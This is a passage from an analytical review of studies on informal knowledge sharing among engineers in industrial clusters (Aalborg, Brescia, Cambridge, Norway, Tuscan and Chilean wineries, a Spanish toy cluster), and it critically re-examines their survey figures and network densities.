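Dahl and Pedersen treated the clause as a sign of restrictive management, reasoning that firms which use clauses also tend to discourage staff from sharing knowledge. They concluded that such firms succeed in limiting informal networking. In the 2005 analysis in Pedersen's thesis, the link between clauses and contacts remained significant after controlling for education, experience, job, job changes and past projects. But clauses had no significant effect on whether engineers learned something usable or on how they valued it. He and Dahl inferred that a clause can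 prevent people from forming contacts but does not stop knowledge from passing once a contact exists.

None of this shows that the clauses reduce contacts. A clause restricts an engineer's next job but doesn't forbid talking to a friend at another firm, so any effect on contacts has to be indirect. The difference may come from the employer. Dahl and Pedersen cite interviews by Lorenzen and Mahnke, who found that multinationals often discouraged local networking in the Danish firms they bought and encouraged networking within the company. If the multinationals also used more clauses, their engineers would have fewer local contacts even if the clauses had no effect. The researchers could not check this because the replies were anonymous.

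The influence could also run the other way. An engineer with friends at several firms hears about other openings, and is in a better position to refuse a contract with a clause. People with strict employers may also have been less willing to admit to outside contacts on a form that their manager had passed on, even an anonymous one. The difference also amounts to only nine people. About 35 of the 56 engineers with a clause had a contact, and 44 would have had one if they had been as likely to as the others.

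In Pedersen's thesis, engineers with a clause were less likely to know former colleagues at other firms (a correlation of −0.18), but about as likely as other engineers to know former classmates (0.05) or private friends (−0.05). A ban on talking to outsiders should affect all three kinds of contact. The pattern makes more sense if firms with clauses lost fewer people to their neighbours, which would leave the remaining staff with fewer former colleagues nearby. In that case clauses might help firms keep staff, as their wording suggests, without making anyone more discreet. But this is only one possible reading of a modest correlation.

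Asking engineers what they received is also a poor way to test whether clauses work, because employers use clauses to protect what an engineer knows. An engineer with a clause could have told a friend everything about a new handset, heard nothing useful in return, and been counted as having acquired no knowledge.

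## Brescia: machine builders who talk in small circles

Three in four of the Aalborg engineers who replied knew someone at another local firm. Around Brescia, a manufacturing city between Milan and Verona, the share was less than half that. *Knowledge codification and the geography of innovation* (Lissoni, 2001) reports a survey of electronic and mechanical engineers in four industries there, apparently about 200 people. Lissoni also wrote the critique of knowledge spillovers with Breschi, and his own evidence for it came from Brescia.

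### How far the talk went

Dahl and Pedersen compare Lissoni's results with their own and report that 30% of the engineers in his study had some kind of relationship with engineers at other firms. Of these relationships, 60% involved technical discussion, 27% were limited to asking for or giving general suggestions, and 15% included talk about current projects. The right-hand column of the table gives these figures as shares of all the engineers.

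| What the relationship involved | Share of relationships | Share of all engineers, if each had one relationship |
|---|---|---|
| any relationship | 100% | 30% |
| technical discussion | 60% | 18% |
| general suggestions only | 27% | 8% |
| talk about current projects | 15% | 4.5% |

In a sample of 200, the last row would be nine people.

The conversion depends on the assumption in the column heading, which Dahl and Pedersen also make when they equate the 60% with 18% of the sample. Suppose 60 engineers had two relationships each, and 18 of the 120 relationships included talk about current projects. If 18 different engineers had these relationships, they would be 9% of the sample, not 4.5%. If a few sociable people had most of the relationships and did most of this talking, the share would be lower than 4.5%.

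The starting figure is also uncertain, because later papers give it as either 30% or 36%. Only 30% fits the other numbers, since 60% of 30 is 18, while 60% of 36 is nearly 22. Using 36% would raise the share who talked about current projects only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

Lissoni's figures do not fully support his conclusion, as Dahl and Pedersen summarize it, that informal contacts do not go beyond the exchange of general information. If the general suggestions count as technical discussion, a third of the relationships (60% minus 27%) went beyond them. In fewer than half of these, the engineers discussed current projects, and Dahl and Pedersen do not say what the others discussed. The rest may have concerned finished machines, or a particular fault that only one of the engineers had met before.

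However, a designer who tells a customer's engineer how the customer's new machine is coming along is doing his job, not leaking information. Lissoni found that personal communication mattered more for sharing knowledge with customers than with competitors. Some of the nine people may have been talking to customers, in which case even fewer told a rival anything about work in progress.

The Brescia and Aalborg figures are quite different across all engineers but quite similar among engineers with a contact. In Aalborg, about an eighth of the engineers with a contact had learned about new products, while in Brescia 15% of relationships touched on current projects. Having a contact at all was two and a half times as common in Aalborg, so this difference accounts for most of the gap between the two places.

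Engineers in Brescia and Aalborg were asked different questions, which limits the comparison. Two engineers can discuss a gearbox for an hour without either learning anything usable, so the Brescia figure for technical discussion (60%) should be higher than the Aalborg figure for usable knowledge (41%), as it is. Lissoni may also have meant something more substantial by a relationship than the Aalborg researchers meant by a contact, which would lower the share of engineers who had one and raise the share of relationships that included technical discussion. If there were only about 60 relationships, the true share that included talk about current projects could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 26%.

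### A vocabulary that outsiders cannot follow

Lissoni's explanation starts with Brescia's firms, which tend to specialise in narrow niches and adapt each product to the customer. Such a firm works with the same few customers and suppliers for years, and its engineers get to know theirs. Successful deals create small groups of engineers who are linked by trust and reputation, with each group centred on one firm. Firms don't set up these groups by contract, but the members respect each firm's way of protecting its knowledge.

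While solving problems together, the members develop names for recurring faults, solutions that worked and past jobs that serve as reference points. Breschi and Lissoni call this vocabulary a codebook, even if nobody has written it down. When members write to each other, they mention a few entries and leave the reader to supply the rest.

*How Many Networks in a Local Cluster?* (Lissoni and Pagani, 2003) studies textile machinery, one of the Brescia area's industries. An imagined example from that industry shows how shorthand keeps knowledge within the group that developed it. Suppose a Brescia firm builds looms for a silk weaver, and the threads snap whenever a loom runs above a certain speed. Engineers from the loom maker, the weaver and the foundry that casts the frames spend a winter on the problem. They find that the frame shakes at that speed and the cam lifting the threads jerks them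 just as the shaking is worst. They stiffen the frame with a rib and reshape the cam so that it lifts more gradually. The next order goes to the workshop with the note "soft cam, rib as on the Como looms, two tenths at the guide."

Everyone who was there that winter can build the loom from this note. An engineer from a pump factory across the road could understand every word and still not be able to build it, because he does not know the shape of the soft cam, where the rib goes on the Como looms, or which gap should be two tenths of a millimetre. He might guess that the rib makes the frame stronger, when its purpose is to keep the frame from shaking at working speed. The foundry's engineer could still follow the note if he moved to Turin.

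Lissoni's title refers to codification because people in the loom example wrote their knowledge down. Those who could use it were the people who shared the experience behind it, wherever they lived. This differs from the usual account of clusters, in which knowledge stays local because people cannot write it down. Breschi and Lissoni argue that a group with a private vocabulary can even publish articles without giving much away. An article shows a possible research partner what its authors are good at, and the partner then has to come to them for the rest.

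The vocabulary also has a drawback for the members. Breschi and Lissoni point out that people who owe each other favours inside the group may turn down contacts outside it. The pump engineer might know a good deal about vibration, but the loom designers won't learn any of it if they never talk to him.

A shared vocabulary gives a firm the least protection against the competitors it worries about most. The pump engineer was never going to build a rival loom, but another loom maker might, and its engineers could guess much of the note because they have probably met the same shaking frames and snapped threads. They could also buy one of the looms, take it apart and measure the cam, although they would still have to work out which yarns and speeds it was meant for. The less a copier already knows, the more the vocabulary slows copying and raises its cost, which is Cohen and Levinthal's point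 about absorptive capacity seen from the owner's side.

Lissoni's account therefore depends on loyalty to keep knowledge from direct competitors. Loyalty should limit engineers to generic matters when they talk to people from rival networks. The survey figures are consistent with this, but they would look the same if most engineers had no direct competitor nearby to talk to, which is a real possibility in an area full of narrow niches. Separating the two explanations would require looking only at relationships between engineers whose firms compete for the same orders, and seeing how often they discussed current projects.

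Some firms apparently did not trust loyalty or vocabulary to protect their knowledge once an engineer changed employer, since a designer who moves to a rival takes the vocabulary along and can explain the note to new colleagues. Breschi and Lissoni suggest that local companies with ambitious projects may tacitly agree not to bid for each other's best specialists, and they cite Lissoni's interviews with designers of textile machines in northern Italy. They also argue that a network can withstand losing someone occasionally, because much of what a designer knows is only useful together with the firm's other people and routines. This should also make skilled staff reluctant to leave, though they admit that the evidence for this is weaker.

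### Dahl and Pedersen's reply

Dahl and Pedersen agreed that their results conflicted with Lissoni's and attributed the conflict to differences between the two places. In their 2003 draft, they pointed out that Lissoni had covered a larger area and a broader range of industries, whereas Aalborg was a small cluster with one core technology. In the 2004 version, they added that mechanical engineering was more mature than Aalborg's technology. They suggested that mechanical engineers faced smaller technical challenges and so had less reason to look outside the firm for news of future developments.

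Distance probably explains the least. Schrader's steel managers were spread over the whole United States, yet most of them shared technical information with other firms. Dahl and Pedersen cite that result as a sign that such relationships survive long distances. Managers tend to have more contacts than other engineers, but a drive across one Italian province probably would not put off people who wanted to talk.

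The mix of industries is a much better explanation, and it is very nearly Lissoni's own. An engineer who designs looms has little to ask one who designs pumps. In Aalborg almost everyone worked with radio signals, about half the respondents had studied at the same university, and makers of mobile phones had to meet the same published standard. Most of the cluster shared a technical vocabulary before anyone changed jobs or worked on a joint project. If people need a shared vocabulary to learn from each other, useful contacts should be more common in a place like Aalborg than in one like Brescia. Dahl and Pedersen are right that Aalborg's single technology is a reason why Lissoni's figures need not apply there, but for the same reason Aalborg's higher figures do not count against his explanation.

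Their point about maturity is harder to accept. Engineers in a young industry have more to ask about, but their friends also have more reason not to answer, because firms that spend heavily on new knowledge want to keep it. Breschi and Lissoni concluded from earlier studies that knowledge sharing is less likely where technology changes quickly. Dahl and Pedersen themselves set much the same limit on collective invention. Fast change should also make a group's vocabulary harder for outsiders to keep up with, since new parts and methods bring new terms.

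In the relationships they did have, Brescia's engineers seem to have been no less curious about technical matters than Aalborg's, though the two surveys were worded differently. Most of these relationships involved technical discussion, and talk about current projects was about as common in them as news of new products was among the Aalborg engineers with contacts. Maturity might still explain why fewer Brescia engineers formed relationships, if they felt no need for them.

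Job mobility may explain that better than the industry's age or the engineers' loyalty. Former colleagues were the most common kind of contact in Aalborg, where new firms kept splitting off from old ones and engineers moved between them. If Brescia's firms did agree not to hire each other's specialists, and if designers were reluctant to move anyway, an engineer there would have had fewer former colleagues at nearby firms to phone. Neither Lissoni's figures, as Dahl and Pedersen report them, nor their own reply includes a count of job changes in Brescia that would test this.

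## Cambridge: outside contacts compared with other sources

In *Knowledge-sourcing of R&D workers in different job positions*, Franz Huber compared outside contacts with other sources of knowledge, such as colleagues, manuals and search engines, in the information technology cluster around Cambridge, England. The Aalborg and Brescia surveys did not make this comparison, and Dahl and Pedersen had recommended that later surveys do so.

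### Whom he asked

Huber merged two databases into a list of about 220 firms that developed hardware or software, leaving out companies that only sold services. He drew 100 of them at random, 70 in software and 30 in hardware. Hardware firms were much more willing to take part, and the final 46 included 21 hardware firms and 25 software firms. Each firm then chose people at up to six levels, from a managing director who did research or development down to a junior with less than two years in the industry. Over 11 months, Huber interviewed 105 people in person, for about 45 minutes on average, using a questionnaire and open questions.

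The resulting sample is mostly senior people in small firms. It contains 47 managers (14 managing directors and 33 heads of research or technology), 34 senior engineers, 17 mid-level engineers and only seven juniors. Half of the firms employed 20 or fewer people in Cambridge, and half had nine or fewer working on research and development there.

Huber defined a contact more broadly than the Aalborg researchers had. He counted anyone, anywhere in the world, who worked at another organisation and whom the respondent knew personally and talked to about work beyond their official duties. The two could have met through a contract between their employers, and 12% of the most important contacts were customers. A broad definition should make outside contacts look more important, so any low ratings are more convincing.

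In *Contextualising the Role of Extra-Firm Personal Networks*, an earlier conference paper on the same interviews, Huber reports asking people to name up to four outside contacts who had mattered most for work-related knowledge in the past year. About one in six (16.5%) could not name any, and three quarters could not name four.

### Colleagues came first

Huber asked people how important various sources had been in the past year when they faced a problem and did not know the solution. He asked the same about keeping up with new technology. They rated each source from 1 (very important) to 7 (not important at all). The table shows the average ratings, where lower means more important.

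| Source | Solving problems: engineers | Solving problems: managers | Keeping up: engineers | Keeping up: managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colleagues on the same site | 1.43 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| the internet, apart from forums | 2.66 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| documents within the firm | 3.50 | 3.87 | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| professional publications | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.21 | 3.61 |
| online forums and email lists | 3.80 | 4.13 | 3.82 | 4.35 |
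| colleagues at the firm's other sites | 4.65 | 3.29 | 5.53 | 3.62 |
| contacts at other firms or research institutions | 4.78 | 3.86 | 4.30 | 3.43 |
| strangers at trade fairs and similar events | not asked | not asked | 4.98 | 3.91 |

For solving problems, 92.9% of engineers and 74.4% of managers gave colleagues on site one of the top two ratings. Only 14.5% of engineers and 30.4% of managers rated outside contacts that highly.

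These percentages come from the conference paper. The later version, in the journal Research Policy, splits the respondents into five job levels instead of two groups. In that version, 46.2% of managing directors, 24.2% of heads of research and 24.2% of senior engineers rated outside contacts as important or very important for solving problems, and no mid-level or junior engineer did. These shares fit six managing directors, eight heads of research and eight senior engineers. That makes 14 of 46 managers and eight of 55 engineers, the same 30.4% and 14.5% as in the conference paper.

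Huber concluded that outside contacts were the least important source for solving problems. This is true of the engineers, but the managers rated contacts slightly ahead of publications and forums, and level with their own firm's documents. For keeping up with technology, the managers ranked contacts third, behind the internet and colleagues on site.

Engineers rated outside contacts better on average for keeping up (3.95) than for solving problems (4.39), with lower scores being better. The youngest engineers account for much of this difference. Juniors gave 4.3 for keeping up and 5.5 for solving problems, and mid-level engineers gave 4.6 and 5.6. Senior engineers gave 4.2 for both, although Huber writes that contacts mattered more for keeping up at every level. He expected the difference because a friend elsewhere is unlikely to know about the particular fault an engineer is working on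 but may well have tried a new tool.

He attributes the managers' higher ratings to their spending much of their time in meetings with people from outside, while engineers often need to avoid meetings to get anything done. In Aalborg, too, managers with a contact were more likely than research engineers to have learned something usable.

### Where the colleagues got it

The figures rank the immediate sources of knowledge, wherever it originated. A colleague who explains how a previous employer solved the same problem counts as an internal source, although the knowledge came from outside. A principal engineer at a hardware firm told Huber that he searched the web first, and that if the problem concerned the firm's work, "there will be someone in this building who will be an expert on it". He added that people join from other companies and pass on what they know, which Breschi and Lissoni would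 recognise as knowledge moving through hiring.

Knowledge can also enter a firm through a gatekeeper, the management scholar Thomas Allen's term for someone who keeps up with outside sources and to whom colleagues turn for advice. If a managing director heard from a friend that a chip supplier was about to drop a component and told the engineers over lunch, the engineers would credit a colleague, and only the director would credit the friend. Huber says he could not examine this in detail because he had not interviewed everyone in each firm, but the high ratings from managing directors are consistent with it. Outside contacts may therefore matter more to a firm than the average engineer's answer suggests.

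The small size of the firms probably does not exaggerate the importance of colleagues. Someone with eight research colleagues has fewer people to ask than someone with 800, and so has more reason to phone a friend elsewhere. If colleagues rank first even in small firms, they should lead by a wider margin in large ones. But small firms tend to specialise narrowly, and an engineer who knows nobody else in the same speciality has no useful friend to phone, which would lower the rating of outside contacts. Huber wanted other researchers to check whether the pattern holds in other industries and regions.

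The zero in the published version is uncertain because the sample included so few juniors. It seems to cover about 22 people, counting the mid-level engineers, and none out of 22 would not be surprising even if one such engineer in ten valued outside contacts for solving problems. The shortage of juniors also affects the 14.5%, since senior engineers gave all eight of the high ratings and made up well over half of the sample. If juniors were a larger share of the firms' full staff than of the sample, the true figure would be lower.

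The firms chose the interviewees, which may also have biased the sample. Huber suspects that they avoided putting forward shy people, who are likely to have fewer friends in the industry. If so, the real ratings for contacts would be even lower. But a firm could also have held back its best-connected engineer for being too busy or too talkative.

One of Huber's results points in the other direction. About 45 people who said their firm competed mainly on cutting-edge technology rated outside contacts at 3.2 for keeping up, while the 19 whose firms competed mainly on knowledge of the market rated them at 5.1. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. The ratings for solving problems were 3.9 and 5.0, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. Firms at the cutting edge usually have the most to lose when their employees talk to outsiders, so the ratings for the whole sample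 are a poor guide to them. However, some of the contacts will have been university researchers, and Huber's question did not separate these from engineers at rival firms.

### What people could learn only from a contact

A source that ranks low overall can still be the only place to learn a particular thing, so Huber asked people whether any knowledge relevant to their jobs was available only through personal contacts. More than half said none was. Nearly half named some kind of business knowledge, and about 15% named technical knowledge. Almost everyone who named anything therefore named business knowledge, and most of those who named technical knowledge must have named both.

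Huber used "business knowledge" to mean all non-technical knowledge, including knowledge of customers, competitors and how to run a company. Most of the people who mentioned it were senior managers. They used contacts to assess potential recruits and to exchange experiences of managing staff. One wanted to know whether potential clients could pay, and another had needed advice on venture capital. A head of development at a very small software firm said that he and his contacts talked about business because technical information was increasingly available online.

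The most frequent answer was that contacts help managers understand the market. The managing director of a small software company called this gossip and said a few minutes of it could show which products other companies wanted to develop, whether they were moving into a new market and how well that was going. Huber rightly treats such talk as a sign that contacts carry less technology than the literature on clusters assumes, but it is also firm-specific knowledge. A company may lose more if a competitor hears of its plan to enter a market than if the competitor learns how its software sorts a list. Dividing knowledge into business and technical therefore doesn't show how much of it the other firms would have wanted to keep secret.

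The technical knowledge that people named falls mostly into two kinds. The first is practical experience, which several hardware engineers mentioned. One said that electronics relies on many rules of thumb that university courses don't teach. Every example concerned physical materials, and none came from a software developer. These cases resemble the laser builders' trouble with the capacitor. But Huber notes that engineers learn much of this practical knowledge from colleagues in their own firm.

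The other kind was unpublished work. A senior engineer at a medium-sized hardware firm told Huber that his company was at the cutting edge in several fields with few people in them, and that some of those people had not yet published what they were doing. He found it useful to try out ideas on them, "which we do". This is the study's clearest case of engineers at different organisations discussing unpublished work, and both sides shared ideas. Only a few people, from very few companies, said that contacts gave them this kind of lead, which lasted a short time, until somebody published. Many others at equally advanced companies did not mention it.

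Contacts were also useful when they had no exclusive knowledge. Several people trusted a friend's opinion of a product more than a trade magazine's, which might be marketing. Others said contacts told them nothing they could not find elsewhere, but valued the time they saved. A developer at a very small software firm said most of what he needed was in print or online, but someone who had already had the same problem could name the cause at once or tell him what to read. Otherwise he might spend a long time assembling the answer from several sources, or reinvent it.

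This last use helps explain why the surveys seem to disagree. In Aalborg, 31% learned something usable, while 14.5% of Cambridge engineers rated contacts highly. An engineer who was saved an afternoon by a phone call could truthfully say he had learned something usable and still rate contacts as unimportant, since he would have found the answer anyway.

As in Aalborg, the ratings come from the people who received the knowledge, and a single valuable disclosure in a year would hardly affect the ratings. Huber did not measure how contacts affected the performance of the engineers or their firms. He also did not look at leakage to competitors, which he recommended for future studies.

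### Jobs and reputation

Huber (2010), in *Do Clusters Really Matter for Innovation Practices in Information Technology*, used the same interviews to ask whether being in Cambridge helped. He asked how far it benefited people's work to have many innovative firms and research institutions in the region, again on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). This wording comes from *Hi-tech cluster workers ‘make reluctant social networkers’* (2011), an announcement by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funded him. The most common answer was 7, and almost two thirds of the engineers chose 5, 6 or 7. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows regional innovation policy, 49.1% saw no benefit to their work.

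Those who saw no benefit most often said they could do their jobs without talking to anyone at local firms. If they needed an outside specialist, they went online, and the specialist was as likely to be in California as in Cambridge. Managers of small firms complained that neighbouring firms competed for the same staff and pushed up wages and rents, and that their own customers were far away.

The benefits people did name had little to do with exchanging technology. Many had chosen Cambridge because they could find another job there without moving their families, an advantage Marshall called a constant market for skill. The city's name also impressed foreign customers and helped firms attract venture capital. Some mentioned suppliers, research projects with the university and help for new companies. People also named personal networks, but as a source of business knowledge for managers.

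Answers to another of Huber's questions fit this. He asked people whether personal relationships with professional colleagues elsewhere were very important for success in a job like theirs. He admits the question was rather leading. Three quarters of the managers agreed, but fewer than half of the engineers did. The most common comment, mainly from engineers, was that contacts are very helpful for getting a job but not essential for learning how to do it.

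These answers do not show whether engineers lacked the need to talk or the opportunity. Twelve people told Huber that outside contacts would be important but that they had none. SSTI reports his view that Cambridge has a guarded culture, in which competing firms have not worked closely together and engineers have few occasions to meet. Some of his interviewees had worked in Silicon Valley and found it more sociable. If they were right, the low ratings may partly reflect Cambridge's culture, and engineers elsewhere may get more from contact with engineers at neighbouring firms.

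About two thirds of the most important contacts were outside Cambridge, according to Gates Cambridge's *New research on what works in technology cluster groups* (2011). These contacts were either friends or people working on similar technical problems. Huber found that sharing the same jargon mattered more than being close by, as Breschi and Lissoni had predicted for epistemic communities. However, local contacts offered more varied knowledge. Huber thinks that people who meet regularly can learn to understand each other even when their fields differ.

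Researchers elsewhere could test how far these findings depend on the place and the period. In Cambridge, Cambridge Ahead's *Business Growth and Clusters Cambridge City Region 2015 2024* (2025) suggests surveying companies on the area's business parks and their employees about the advantages and disadvantages they see in being in a Cambridge cluster.

### Chance meetings in Norway

Huber's Cambridge study covered one small region and asked about people his respondents already knew. Writers on clusters also claim that density helps firms because strangers meet by chance and can start collaborating. *Nothing is in the air* (Fitjar and Rodríguez-Pose, 2017) tested this claim across Norway. In 2013 a polling company telephoned the heads of 2,002 firms with more than ten employees, and 542 of these firms also completed an online questionnaire. The researchers asked each firm how its relationship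 began with the outside partner that had been most important for its new products or processes in the past three years.

In 82.2% of cases, one side had deliberately sought out the other. The remaining 17.8% had begun by coincidence or at an informal meeting, and almost half of these meetings took place at a trade fair or another work event, which firms attend partly to meet people. Firms met customers casually more often than any other type of partner (37.9%, compared with 13.1% for suppliers). Only 2% of the firms with partners named a competitor as their most important partner.

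VoxEU's *Purpose-built versus serendipitous innovation links*, the researchers' own summary, states that fewer than 10% of the relationships that help firms innovate begin purely casually, through personal contacts or a meeting outside work. This is based on a figure of 8.2%, which is a share of all the firms in the analysis, including those without a partner. Among the 342 firms that had a partner, the share was 10.2% (35 firms), so the conclusion that few of these relationships begin casually still holds.

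Being close together made less difference than the theory predicts. Firms outside the four largest city regions were about twice as likely as firms inside them to have met their main partner purely by chance (13.2% against about 6%). Distance between the partners may have mattered more. Purely casual meetings had produced 15.6% of partnerships within the firm's own region, compared with 2.9% of those abroad. Fitjar and Rodríguez-Pose found no significant relationship between a partner's location and how the partnership began, but they tested all four kinds of beginning and all three distances together. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap as large as the one between local and foreign partners, but it is easy to overinterpret one comparison chosen after seeing the whole table.

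Purely casual partnerships also seemed to do little for innovation. Of the firms with a purely casual partner, 51.4% had introduced a new product, against 47.6% of firms with no partner and 62.8% of those that found their partner through their own research. The exception was production methods new to the whole industry, which 17.1% of firms with a purely casual partner had introduced, compared with 3.5% of firms with no partner. This difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for firm size, research spending, staff education, foreign ownership and industry.

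That exception amounts to six firms, so it may mean very little. It is interesting because a firm can look up who sells a component, but an unpublished production method is harder to search for, and the firm may not know the method exists until someone mentions it.

Managers may have remembered some lucky encounters as deliberate searches, because a deliberate search sounds better. The researchers also counted a choice as deliberate when a firm sought out a partner after a friend had mentioned the name. About 7% of the deliberate choices followed advice from people with no business relationship to the firm. Fitjar and Rodríguez-Pose add that Norway may be unusual because it is rich and remote and has few large cities.

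The larger difficulty in applying their results to clusters is that the survey recorded partnerships, and engineers can pass on useful information without one. An engineer who heard a useful detail at a barbecue and tried it out at work on Monday would count in Aalborg as having learned something usable, but would not appear in the Norwegian figures because there would be no partner to report. The survey is good evidence that firms seldom find their main collaborators by accident, but much weaker evidence about what engineers tell friends whose firms never collaborate with theirs.

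## Wine and toy clusters: business news and technical advice take different paths

To trace a useful detail from one firm to another, a researcher has to know who talks to whom. The anonymous Aalborg questionnaire could not record this. Researchers studying wine clusters have given the technical heads of the wineries a list of the other wineries and asked which ones they turn to for advice and which they have advised. The researchers then draw the answers as a network, with each winery as a point and arrows running from the giver of advice to the receiver.

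Researchers usually summarise such a drawing by its density, the share of possible links that exist. With n firms and L links, the formula is:

density = L / (n × (n − 1))

In a cluster of ten firms, each could advise nine others, so 90 links are possible. If 20 exist, the density is 20/90, or 0.22. The same 20 links can form very different networks. Each of the ten firms might advise two others, or five firms might all advise one another while the other five neither give nor receive advice. Marshall's picture of knowledge in the air suggests the first network, and Lissoni's small circles suggest the second.

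### Wineries in Tuscany and Chile

Giuliani's *Laggard Clusters as Slow Learners, Emerging Clusters as Locus of Knowledge Cohesion* compares the Colline Pisane, a wine area near Pisa, with the Colchagua Valley in Chile. She chose them for their contrasting fortunes. Between 1994 and 2003 the magazine Wine Spectator mentioned Colchagua 91 times and the Colline Pisane three times.

In late 2003 she interviewed 32 wineries in each place, which by her account were all the producers of fine wine there. She spoke to the oenologist (the specialist who makes the wine), the agronomist or, where a winery had neither, the owner. She asked which local firms the winery turned to for advice in a critical situation, and which firms had benefited from its own technical help. Respondents rated each link from 0 (no importance) to 3 (high), and she merged the two sets of answers into one network per cluster.

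| | Colline Pisane | Colchagua |
|---|---|---|
| wineries | 32 | 32 |
| advice links | 34 | 93 |
| links rated low | 31 | 39 |
| links rated medium | 2 | 29 |
| links rated high | 1 | 25 |
| wineries with few links or none | 28 | 14 |

With 32 wineries, 992 links are possible, so these counts give densities of 0.034 and 0.094. Giuliani published 0.043 and 0.090. The 0.043 looks like 0.034 with its digits swapped, but she uses it to calculate that Colchagua's network is about twice as dense. By the link counts, it is nearly three times as dense.

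Even in Colchagua, more than nine in ten of the possible links between wineries did not exist. The average winery advised about three others there and about one in the Colline Pisane. These wineries are neighbours making the same product in the same climate, so they should understand each other's problems better than Brescia's loom and pump designers do. One Tuscan respondent said that firms exchanged knowledge "every now and then, when they meet in special occasions", such as tasting fairs.

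Density also depends on which firms are on the list. Colchagua had roughly 100 wine producers, many of whom made wine for themselves or sold it in bulk. If the list had included all of them and the extra 68 had neither given nor taken advice, the density would have been below 0.01.

The comparison can't show that advice made Colchagua successful. Thirty-one of the Tuscan wineries were micro or small firms, while most of the Chilean ones were medium-sized, seven belonged to large national producers and six had foreign owners. Bigger, more ambitious wineries can employ more specialists, who then have more to discuss with each other.

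### Who sits at the centre

Giuliani and Bell (2004), in *When micro shapes the meso*, divided Colchagua's wineries into a core of 14, which mostly advised each other, and a periphery of 18. They reported the density of advice within and between the two groups.

These densities can't be shares of possible links, although the paper describes them that way. The core's 14 wineries have 182 possible links among them, so the density of 0.571 for advice within the core would mean 104 links, more than the 93 in the whole cluster. The figures do make sense if each link is weighted by its rating. The ratings of the 93 links add up to 172 (39 × 1 + 29 × 2 + 25 × 3), and multiplying each of the four densities by its number of possible links and adding the results also gives 172.

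| Advice passing | Points | Share of all points | Share of possible links |
|---|---|---|---|
| from core to core | 104 | 60% | 18% |
| from core to periphery | 39 | 23% | 25% |
| from periphery to core | 21 | 12% | 25% |
| from periphery to periphery | 8 | 5% | 31% |

Advice in Colchagua was therefore spread very unevenly, and the wineries on the periphery exchanged almost none with each other. But the core of 14 made up nearly half the wineries on the list, and about a third of the advice, weighted by importance, passed between core and periphery. "A few firms" better describes the Colline Pisane, where Giuliani found five overlapping groups of three wineries. A handful of firms connected these groups, and the network would have broken up if they had left the industry.

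Giuliani and Bell explain each winery's position by its absorptive capacity, which they measured with an index combining the technical staff's education, their experience in the industry, the number of firms they had worked for before, and how much the winery experimented. Wineries in the core averaged 0.58 on this index and those in the periphery −0.45. The 14 wineries with few links or none averaged −0.88, which Giuliani and Bell take as a sign that a firm needs a minimum of knowledge before it can use its neighbours' advice.

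They also calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of wineries to see whether the one with the higher index also has more links. Tau was 0.52 for giving advice, which means that, ties aside, about three pairs in four were in the expected order. For receiving advice it was 0.40. A pure measure of absorptive capacity should correlate more strongly with receiving advice than with giving it. The index seems to reflect whether a winery has knowledge worth asking about at least as much as whether it can understand the advice it gets.

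The index may also partly measure how many people an oenologist knows. One who has worked for five wineries scores higher and has five sets of former colleagues to phone, although Østergaard found no such benefit from frequent job changes in Aalborg.

Some wineries that were isolated within Colchagua had strong links elsewhere. Consultants and suppliers had passed technical knowledge to 26 of the 32 wineries, and foreign consultants known as flying winemakers brought in the latest techniques. Wineries pay for much of this help, so a good deal of Colchagua's new knowledge arrived through the market, as Breschi and Lissoni would expect. It could then spread locally for free, because Giuliani and Bell found that some well-connected wineries acted as gatekeepers, learning from outside and advising their neighbours.

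### Does business news travel further?

Giuliani (2007), in *The selective nature of knowledge networks in clusters*, added a third cluster and compared two kinds of network between firms. According to Prota, the business network included any type of business relation, while the knowledge network traced technical advice. Business links were pervasive in all three clusters, but knowledge related to innovation passed selectively and unevenly, following differences in what the firms already knew.

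Prota calls the business network complete, which probably means that it left no winery out. In the strict mathematical sense, a complete network has a density of 1, so every winery would have done business with every other.

Researchers used Giuliani's questionnaire to study an Italian wine cluster and found that its information and knowledge networks had very different structures. Knowledge stayed within a tightly connected community of producers, whose innovation and economic performance also differed from those of the other producers.

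Giuliani's evidence on wine gives fairly good support to the claim that technical knowledge stays with the most capable firms, allowing for the size of Colchagua's core. It does not establish that business news spreads through the whole cluster, because her business network shows where managers had an occasion to talk, not what they told each other. A winery can buy used barrels from its neighbour without either of them mentioning its export plans.

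The two questions also set very different thresholds. Almost any dealing between two firms counts as a business relation, while the question about receiving advice concerned critical situations. If Giuliani had asked whom managers would consult when their biggest customer stopped paying, the business network would surely have been sparser too. Her results still show that firms can do business with each other without passing on technical knowledge, so trade between neighbouring firms can't be used as evidence that they learn from each other.

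Alberti and Pizzurno found the reverse pattern in an Italian aerospace cluster, where technical knowledge was available throughout the cluster and market knowledge was shared more selectively. Managers may be choosy about sharing market knowledge because gossip can give away a company's plans, as Huber's interviews in Cambridge suggest. A winery has less to lose from such gossip if most of its rivals are in other valleys and countries.

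### How the networks form: a Spanish toy cluster

A map of who talks to whom at a single date can't show why two firms talk. If the best oenologists advise each other, they may have sought each other out because they were good, or they may have become good through the advice. Maps of the same firms at different dates help, because a researcher can see which links appeared and what the firms were like beforehand.

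Morrison (2016), in *The dynamics of technical and business knowledge networks in industrial clusters*, followed two networks of informal contacts in a Spanish toy cluster in this way, one for business knowledge and one for technical knowledge. Both concern knowledge, which makes the comparison fairer than comparing advice with business dealings. Models of this kind estimate how much each trait of a firm, or of a pair of firms, changes the chance that a link will form or last. Morrison tested three influences:

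| Influence | Meaning | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| status | firms seek out prominent firms | drove the formation of business links |
| proximity | firms seek out firms that are close to them | more important for technical links |
| embeddedness | firms link up with those they are already tied to, directly or through others | equally important for both |

Suppose a toy maker wants to know whether a large retailer pays on time. The best person to ask is someone at a prominent firm that deals with all the retailers and hears from everyone else, and it doesn't matter much whether that firm makes dolls or board games. If the toy maker's plastic parts warp as they cool, someone who moulds the same plastic and can come over to look at the parts is much more useful than a prominent maker of board games.

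Geographers use "proximity" to mean several kinds of closeness, including similar knowledge as well as short distance. Morrison's result therefore doesn't simply mean that technical advice requires firms to be near each other. All the firms were also in the same cluster, so the study compares close neighbours with slightly more distant ones and doesn't measure how much a firm would lose by being outside the cluster.

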